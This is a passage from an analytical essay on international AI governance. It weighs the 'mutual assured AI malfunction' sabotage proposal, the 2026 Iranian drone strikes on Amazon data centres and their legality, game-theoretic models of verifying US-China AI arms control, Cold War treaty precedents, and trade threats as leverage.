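Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods, and rivals would learn a good deal about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. These arguments are plausible, but they describe a way to slow and manage a race, which is less than the original paper promised.

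Nuclear deterrence also works because a victim can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that under MAIM this ability deters the saboteur rather than the state developing AI, because a state whose AI project is sabotaged still has its nuclear forces. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might well prefer the risk of American dominance to a nuclear response.

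Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say it depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out the sabotage, and they compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The point about attribution is a good one, since sabotage can set a project back even if nobody knows who did it. The comparison with Iran is weaker, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and still hit back in 2026.

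Deterrence also depends on how long an attack would delay the victim. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike on a city, but AI developers monitor training closely and can return to the last version saved before the damage. The MIRI essay notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he never saw either stop. Although a few games are weak evidence, the pattern makes sense. If one country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, it ends up three months behind, with the same reason to sabotage its rival that the rival had before.

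That might still suit Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope only to delay superintelligence for some years. But each round would give both governments another chance to misjudge an attack.

### The main objections and the replies

For MAIM to work, each government has to know how close the other is to the forbidden capability. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can know this. Monitoring chips and data centres would not reveal better algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency could report it. Spying may make matters worse, because a rival cannot easily tell an agent checking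 on its progress from one stealing its secrets.

A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say that any race to superintelligence brings them, with or without MAIM. Poor information would be dangerous in any such race, but MAIM makes a false alarm more harmful because both governments would have prepared their sabotage in advance and announced that they will use it. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because without inspectors a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat that is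 supposed to gain them access.

The red line is also vague. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what level of AI development China should act if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually. Hendrycks would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which he expects to take months, leaving time to respond. Abecassis replies that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. The share of research that AI does also rises smoothly, and a model built for ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too.

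According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence can work despite some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious. If AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research one month and 65 percent the next, no comparable event marks the change, and a rival that tolerated the first level will find it hard to justify attacking over the second.

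Wildeford and Delaney think a state could hide its AI project underground or spread training across several sites, and that developers could rebuild what they lost. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data centre can make construction take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They add that it would be very hard to cool and that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

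For now, the largest data centres are probably hard to hide, since outsiders such as Epoch AI can already track them. Dispersing computing capacity is easier, at least for the United States, where several companies have huge campuses. China has far less compute and would struggle to replace it, so the same attack would hurt China for longer. This imbalance could tempt Washington to think it would win an exchange of sabotage, and it gives Beijing a strong reason to disperse and hide its compute.

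The most serious objection is that an attack might start the war the threat was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI as capable as the best humans. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others, and they see this as a reason not to race at all. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the temptation to attack already exists and that agreed steps would at least give it some order. They think a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They admit that few governments share this view yet, but expect that to change as officials grasp the stakes.

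Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly one country could pull ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, who put China about six months behind, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because China might steal the model and could probably protect enough of its nuclear forces to retaliate. If leads stay that small, neither government has much reason to risk a war over them. If recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into an enormous one, a threat to attack would be much more credible, but there would be little time to confirm what was happening.

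The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier for outsiders to observe than research, and stopping them would have a greater effect than spoiling a training run. But it would also mean giving up, or at least postponing, many of the benefits of advanced AI, which neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any wish to do.

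### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. *Clouds of war* (2026), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

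The drones could stop the servers without destroying them. According to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from the water used on the fires. 404 Media reports that the fire department at one site in the Emirates cut off both the main power supply and the backup generators while it fought the blaze. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who explained that chillers and generators are exposed and easy to hit, and that losing some of the chillers can be enough to shut a data centre down.

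Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Cloud companies divide each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that one can fail without the others. The UAE cloud region has three, and outages affected two of them at once. This design copes well with accidents but much less well with an enemy who chooses several targets.

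In a further attack on 1 April, a drone struck an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Iran also said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that Dubai's government denied this. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main hub in Bahrain. Bahraini, American and Amazon representatives had not responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

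Repairs were slow. On 30 April Amazon said its cloud region in the Emirates would take several months to recover, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering data held only in one of the three Emirati zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Amazon was replacing equipment but gave no date for reopening. Because of the later strikes, it is impossible to say how long the damage of 1 March alone would have lasted.

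Iran's stated reasons for the attacks changed over time. The Fars news agency first said that the attack on Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In April the Guards described a strike there as retaliation for assassinations, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They said the July attack was retaliation for an American strike the day before on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

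RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used these data centres. It suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, send a message to firms that support the American military, and disrupt daily life. The Georgia Tech article adds that Iran may have hit the data centres simply because they were easy targets. They are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, and Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, some of which hit airports and hotels.

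By July, at least, Iran was presenting its strikes as punishment for particular American acts, as a state attempting deterrence by punishment would. There is little sign that this deterred the United States, which had already been bombing Iran for days when the Guards made their July claim. An attack on an Amazon building added little to the harm it had already accepted by going to war.

On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data centre in Tehran run by the state-owned Bank Sepah. At the end of the month Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. They had worked out that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

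The Emirates are now rethinking the campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people, says the first phase will continue with extra protection, while the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, underground halls and sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by September, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

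Data centres in the United States and China are physically vulnerable too. Cheap drones can put a modern data centre out of use for months, and a great power has much better weapons than Iran. Amazon's customers could move because Amazon had room elsewhere, but a laboratory that lost a whole campus of the newest chips would have trouble finding another. Its models would survive if it kept copies somewhere else, so it would lose time and hardware but perhaps not much knowledge.

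In terms of Abecassis's conditions, the Gulf strikes are decent evidence that states have the means to carry out the threat, but almost no evidence that they would be willing to. Iran was already under bombardment, it hit the territory of third countries, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, by contrast, would be an attack on the soil of a nuclear power at peace.

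### When the law of war allows an attack on a data centre

Under the law of war, armed forces may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a building becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The relevant criteria for data centres are current use and "purpose", which here means intended future use.

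An Amazon building is a legitimate target only if that particular building serves the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make all of the company's buildings targets. A building that processes intelligence or runs AI for military planning would qualify, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel files would not, even if the rangers worked for the Army Corps of Engineers. A site that trained a military model before the war would not qualify either if the armed forces no longer use it and do not plan to.

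The prevailing view is that attackers must treat a building as civilian if they are in doubt about its status. An army therefore may not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what it is for, which is roughly what Fars said Iran had done. American rules generally keep government data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises an exception, so the Gulf sites probably did not handle the most sensitive work. Nobody has published proof either way. The strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the sites or was almost certain to use them.

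Most large clouds serve soldiers and civilians from the same buildings. Under the prevailing view, military use makes the entire building a military objective, but an attack must still not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. In weighing that harm, the United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers inside the building separately, at least when an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. The United States has the most commercial data centres, yet it holds the view that protects them least.

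Losing access to a bank account does not count under either view unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. A hospital system failure that left patients without treatment would count if the attacker could have foreseen it. But cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building, and workloads move around constantly, so an attacker would often have to guess who would be affected.

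Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians by keeping military data separate from civilian data where feasible. South Korea keeps its defence data in a separate centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. The digital rights group SMEX goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, but it also asks governments and operators to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Separation would help make that position workable, because an army that relies on a commercial cloud currently gives its enemy a legal argument for bombing the data centres that host it.

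These rules apply once a war has begun. MAIM's hardest case comes earlier, when a government at peace wants to destroy a laboratory that is about to succeed. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first against an imminent attack, but even that claim would be hard to apply to a commercial research project whose military use lay in the future. When Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, they are in effect proposing a change in the law. Governments that feared for their survival might attack without waiting for that change, but they would find it harder to keep their allies.

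### How dispersal, hardening and siting abroad change the incentives

A large AI data centre is an expensive civilian asset, and the fear of losing it should make its owner cautious, as with a city in the Cold War. But data centres can also support military operations. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model, running on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran. An enemy that expects war therefore has a reason to destroy such a system early, as it would bombers parked in the open.

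Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay exposed to attack. This makes sense as long as data centres are mostly like cities, in that losing them would hurt a country without disarming its military. The advice becomes more dangerous as an army depends more on data centres in combat, because a rival then gains more by striking them first.

Dispersing data centres makes a first strike less rewarding. An attacker able to hit two sites could destroy an entire five-gigawatt campus, but only a fifth of the same capacity if it were split evenly among ten sites. Dispersal would slow the connections between chips and give inspectors more places to visit. It would also weaken MAIM, because a state whose compute is spread out has less to fear from sabotage if it races. For the United States and China, dispersal still probably prevents more trouble than it causes, because a crisis over Taiwan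 could come at any time and nobody has agreed on a red line for AI.

Whether hardening data centres would provoke a rival depends on how far it goes. Interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete and spare cooling would have helped against Iran's drones but would leave a site open to a great power's missiles, so they should not alarm Beijing or Washington much. Deep burial would give a rival a reason to attack early. It could extend construction in the United States from about two years to between six and ten, and the rival would see the work coming and know that it would lose its chance to attack once the site was finished.

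Putting data centres abroad spreads the risk, and RUSI notes that moving work between countries can provide resilience that no single country's data centres could. But moving that work depends on a limited number of cables, seventeen of which run through the Red Sea. Putting data centres abroad can also spread a war, because, as UNIDIR warns, an army that wants to cut off its enemy's cloud may feel compelled to strike in neutral countries far from the fighting. The owner's country may also respond less forcefully to an attack on someone else's territory. Iran could hit an American company without attacking American territory, and in a crisis China might hope to do the same. The Emirates have already agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips, so Beijing would have less to lose there than it once did.

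Washington can use licensing rules like the one of November 2026, rather than sabotage, to restrict the compute that China rents abroad. China has no comparable legal power over American data centres, so it would have fewer options short of an attack if it wanted to stop an American AI project directly.

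## When the threat of retaliation can sustain an arms control agreement

A country could use sabotage or embargoes to hurt a rival that refuses to limit its AI development. If the United States and China had agreed to limits, each could respond to cheating more simply, by ceasing to comply itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make verifiable claims, notes that arms control agreements generally rely on this kind of reciprocity. Game theory can help determine when reciprocity is enough to deter cheating.

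### Compliance as a repeated game

Suppose two states have agreed to limit their AI programmes, and each decides in every period, perhaps a year, whether to keep to the limits. While both comply, each earns R per period. A state that cheats while the other complies earns T, for temptation. Once the agreement has collapsed, both race and each earns P. T is larger than R because a secret lead is valuable, and R is larger than P because racing is expensive and dangerous. If there were only one period, both states would cheat, so only the prospect of losing R in later periods can restrain them.

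That prospect matters more to a patient state. The discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. If each period is a year and δ = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 percent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years for 81 percent. Earning R in every period forever, starting now, is worth R/(1 − δ), which is ten times R when δ = 0.9.

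Suppose the other side discovers cheating after k periods and then abandons the agreement for good. The cheat earns T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth (T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P. Rearranged, the condition is

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Let R be 3, P be 1 and δ be 0.9. If T is 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the agreement holds if the delay is at most six periods. If T is 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the limit falls to two periods.

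In practice a cheat doesn't know when its rival will find out, or what the rival will do. Let p be the chance that the rival detects cheating in any one period, and c the chance that it punishes cheating it has detected. Cheating for one period gains T − R at once. With probability pc it also costs R − P in every later period, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Complying is at least as good if

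pc ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

A state that plans to keep cheating until its rival punishes it faces the same threshold. With the numbers above, pc must reach 0.11 if T is 5 and 0.33 if T is 9.

| Prize for cheating (T) | Discount factor (δ) | Longest tolerable delay | Smallest sufficient pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 periods | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 periods | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 period | 0.43 |
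| 9 | 0.7 | none | impossible |

Deterrence depends on the chance of detecting cheating (p) multiplied by the chance of punishing it once detected (c), so the lower one is, the higher the other must be. If the rival would punish detected cheating half the time, it needs a 22 percent chance of detection to deter cheating when the prize is small and a 67 percent chance when the prize is large. If the potential cheat thinks it has only a 25 percent chance of being punished if caught, no inspection system can deter it from going after the large prize, because pc cannot exceed 0.25.

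AI probably lowers δ, because leaders who expect the race to end soon have fewer future periods to protect. If they saw a 10 percent chance every two months that someone would win the race, δ would be 0.9 for a two-month period, and the tolerable delay of six periods would be one year instead of six years.

### Forgiveness, false alarms and decisive leads

Abandoning an agreement also hurts the state that was keeping it. In the example, that state's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and both states could get back to 3 by resuming the agreement. A cheating state that expects its rival to see this will assume that c is low.

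A threat to suspend the agreement temporarily is more credible, because a suspension harms the punisher less. If the rival were certain to notice cheating after one period and respond, a suspension of two periods would be enough to deter it when T is 5, and four periods when T is 9. If pc were only one half, the suspension would have to last three periods when T is 5 and eleven when T is 9, and an eleven-year suspension is hardly different from a collapse.

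The rival may also mistake an accident for cheating. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so a laboratory might unintentionally exceed an agreed limit on capability. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Suppose a compliant state has a 5 percent chance per period of setting off a false alarm that ends the agreement. The agreement would then last 20 periods on average, and complying would be worth less. To deter cheating, pc would have to rise from 0.11 to 0.21 for the small prize and from 0.33 to 0.53 for the large one. Requiring both sides to investigate an alarm before responding would reduce this risk, but it would also give a real cheat more time.

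A decisive lead is harder to deal with. The game rests on the assumption that a cheat's payoff falls to P once its rival responds. But a cheat whose lead is already so large that the response no longer matters keeps earning T. Since T is larger than R, it won't comply, however patient it is.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, builds this deadline into a model of a pause in AI development, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes that long because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as the gap narrows. The leader therefore has about a year to notice and restart its own programme.

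Gan's payoffs correspond to T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1. The same formula, (T − R)/(T − P), then gives a threshold of 32 percent. A secret advance is a bad gamble for the follower if its chance of being caught within the year is at least that high. At that threshold, a follower that gambled anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to catch a secret advance more often would need more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

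The leader's time to respond also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Each side also has to pay for more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean they never sign. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, extends the limit to 25.5 months. A two-month delay in restarting cuts it to 10.9 months.

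Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration, so the exact dates mean little. But Gan seems right that two countries make their agreement more fragile if they stop improving their models while continuing to build data centres. That is a problem for Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

The leader must also be willing to resume racing, and Gan shows that it will be only if the position it would recover is worth the extra cost and danger. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower overtake it. Its threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A government that takes warnings about AI more seriously may therefore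 find it harder to convince its rival that it would resume racing.

### Why inspections can put a state in danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states make so few arms control agreements, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government defeat the state they are inspecting. For example, a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles can reveal how to attack the base.

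Any agreement therefore needs enough monitoring for the inspecting state to catch cheating, but not so much that this state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires more monitoring than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

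Iraq is their starkest example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the two countries went to war in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist.

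Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and newspapers could easily report on a battleship, which took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so verifying a limit on them would have required intrusive inspection. Britain refused such inspection, partly because it would have revealed how little war material the country had in stock.

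Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing useful, two states could always reach a deal, however much they stood to gain from cheating. With perfect monitoring, a victim of cheating would learn of it at once and be no worse off than without a deal. This partly answers the problem of decisive leads, but it requires monitoring that is nearly instant and reveals almost nothing useful, which nobody has for AI.

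Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how to steal its models or disable its cooling. If their government had threatened to sabotage dangerous AI projects, the host would have good reason to keep them out. AI's civilian uses also make arms control harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma states face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this line of work to AI. It finds that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell the controlled technology from others and that technology isn't integrated into other activities. It concludes that control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

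An arms control agreement can make cheating easier to detect by also banning some civilian activity. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have verified a ban on all mechanised vehicles without inspectors if they had been willing to give up cars and tractors. A limit on all very large data centres would work the same way, and the main argument against it would be its cost to the civilian economy.

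### What held and what failed in the Cold War treaties

In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear delivery systems. Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without inspections. But the two governments could limit only what satellites could count, and both went on fitting more warheads to each missile. A treaty that limited only data centres might similarly push competition into better algorithms.

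SALT II, signed in 1979, is good evidence that reciprocity can sustain an arms control agreement. The US Senate never ratified it, yet both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan decided to exceed them, citing Soviet violations.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 survived a clear case of cheating. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Reagan administration protested and made it harder to progress on other treaties, but it stayed in the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had time to argue for six years because one radar could not give the Soviet Union a working national missile defence. It might not have that much time if it discovered an illegal AI training run.

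The treaty also had broad support. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that it served disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side at the same time. People who disagreed about what arms control was for could therefore all back it. The United States wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, so it gave the required six months' notice and the treaty ended in 2002.

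The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Verifying the ban required inspections because the missiles' mobile launchers could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and other secrets. The negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of a single missile factory on each side. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a detector solved this problem by measuring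 neutrons from the warheads. They add that nothing comparable exists for AI, since no physical measurement can yet show what harm a system might do.

The INF Treaty held during its inspections, which ended in 2001, and for some years afterwards. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. Washington made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia always denied cheating. Washington waited partly because leaving would free Russia to deploy such missiles openly. China, which had never joined, was also building missiles of this kind, which made the treaty worth less to the United States.

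New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. Both said they would stay within the limits. By the time of the suspension, the two sides had abandoned the INF Treaty and agreements on observation flights and conventional forces, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026.

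None of these treaties ended because a state had secretly gained a decisive lead. More often, one government decided that the agreement was no longer worth keeping, which lowered R, a value that the repeated game holds constant. The record therefore gives more reason for confidence that violations can be detected than that governments will continue to want an agreement. These treaties are also a biased sample, because governments mostly signed ones that they could monitor and whose violation they could survive.

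Some analysts doubt that new agreements are possible. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States defines it, because it would preserve an order they oppose. This is a good reason not to assume that a rival values R as highly as one does oneself, but it doesn't rule out agreements. The Soviet Union also opposed the American-led order and still signed several. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calm times. China is a harder case, since it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces.

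### Threatening trade to bring China into a deal

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or internationally, build AI above a specified level of capability. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how it would work. Until somebody does, a pacing agreement would be hard to enforce, because the parties could not agree on what counts as cheating.

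The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's progress made collaboration the rational course for the United States. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they add that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual pacing deal, because China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place.

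In the repeated game, such a threat would lower P for China. If a collapse left China with 0 instead of 1, the agreement could tolerate a longer delay in detecting Chinese cheating: eight periods instead of six for the small prize, and three instead of two for the large one. The required pc would fall from 0.11 to 0.07 for the small prize and from 0.33 to 0.22 for the large one. This improvement disappears if the cost of a trade war makes Washington half as likely to respond, because China would then need to face a greater chance of detection than it did without the threat.

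Throttling would certainly hurt the United States. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy at over $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. Throttling would cost less, but China could respond by withholding rare earths. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption had already reshaped American chip controls. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is evidence that Washington will still take some risks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a government torn between bargaining over its technology controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects a policy in between. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that c is well below 1.

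An effective threat would also be hard to choose. Threatening to withhold Nvidia's H200 chips would achieve little while Beijing is keeping them out. Broader trade restrictions would hurt more at first, but *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) points out that supply chains rerouted around earlier tariffs. As China replaces foreign technology, P would rise again, and if China had joined the agreement only because of the threat, it would have less reason to stay.

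China would also have to believe that complying would bring relief from tariffs and export controls. The United States has used these measures for many purposes, from fighting the fentanyl trade to selling soybeans. If a new president restored the restrictions after China had slowed its AI development, China would have given up progress for nothing.

Trade threats could be more useful inside an agreement, particularly for China. China has far less compute, so it could do little to punish American cheating by resuming its own AI development, but it could do a good deal by cutting off exports of magnets and refined minerals. If each side could answer minor violations with limited trade measures, neither would have to choose between ignoring them and ending the agreement. This would work only while both sides remained dependent on each other, and trade measures would still be too slow to stop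 a cheating country that was close to a decisive lead.

### Permanent second place

Chinese officials and commentators have given little sign that they would accept a slowdown on American terms. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the same day, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times said both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'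 is not real conflict*).

The Cold War precedent may put Chinese officials off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

The objection is serious in the repeated game. Suppose a deal preserving the American lead is worth only 2 per period to China, while a collapse is still worth 1 and secret cheating 5. China will comply only if it expects the United States to detect cheating within two periods, or if pc is at least 0.33. These are the same demanding limits that applied when the prize was 9. If the deal were worth less to China than open racing, no amount of monitoring would make it comply. Gan's model gives a similar result. The agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months when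 the leader expects to win half of the control at stake in a race, 10.8 months when it expects to win 55 percent, and less than three months when it expects to win 60 percent.

The naval treaties are a historical warning about unequal limits. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it and left the treaty system at the end of 1936. The rise of militarists in Tokyo also contributed, but the ratio gave them a grievance that an equal limit would not have.

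An equal limit on AI capability would let China catch up to an agreed level while the United States waited there. That would answer the complaint about second place but shorten the warning time that keeps the agreement safe. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. Once the two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. No monitoring could deter cheating if even a small lead were decisive, but if a cheater needed a 12-month lead to win, an agreement between equals could last about a year at the same monitoring cost.

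Instead of parity, China could gain benefits such as access to advanced models or relief from some trade restrictions in return for staying behind for a fixed time. The time limit would matter because staying in second place for three years is a much smaller concession than staying there permanently. The Center for American Progress argues that a pacing deal needs mutual self-interest, not trust. On that view, Washington would have to offer China enough to make R clearly better than racing, and the threat of throttling trade could not do that by itself.

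A narrower deal would be easier to sustain. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026), written before the September summit, argues that a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but that cooperation on its most dangerous risks may be possible. If the United States and China agreed only to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, for example, neither would give up its place in the AI race. Cheating in secret would gain them little, so even a modest chance of detection and punishment might be enough to deter it.
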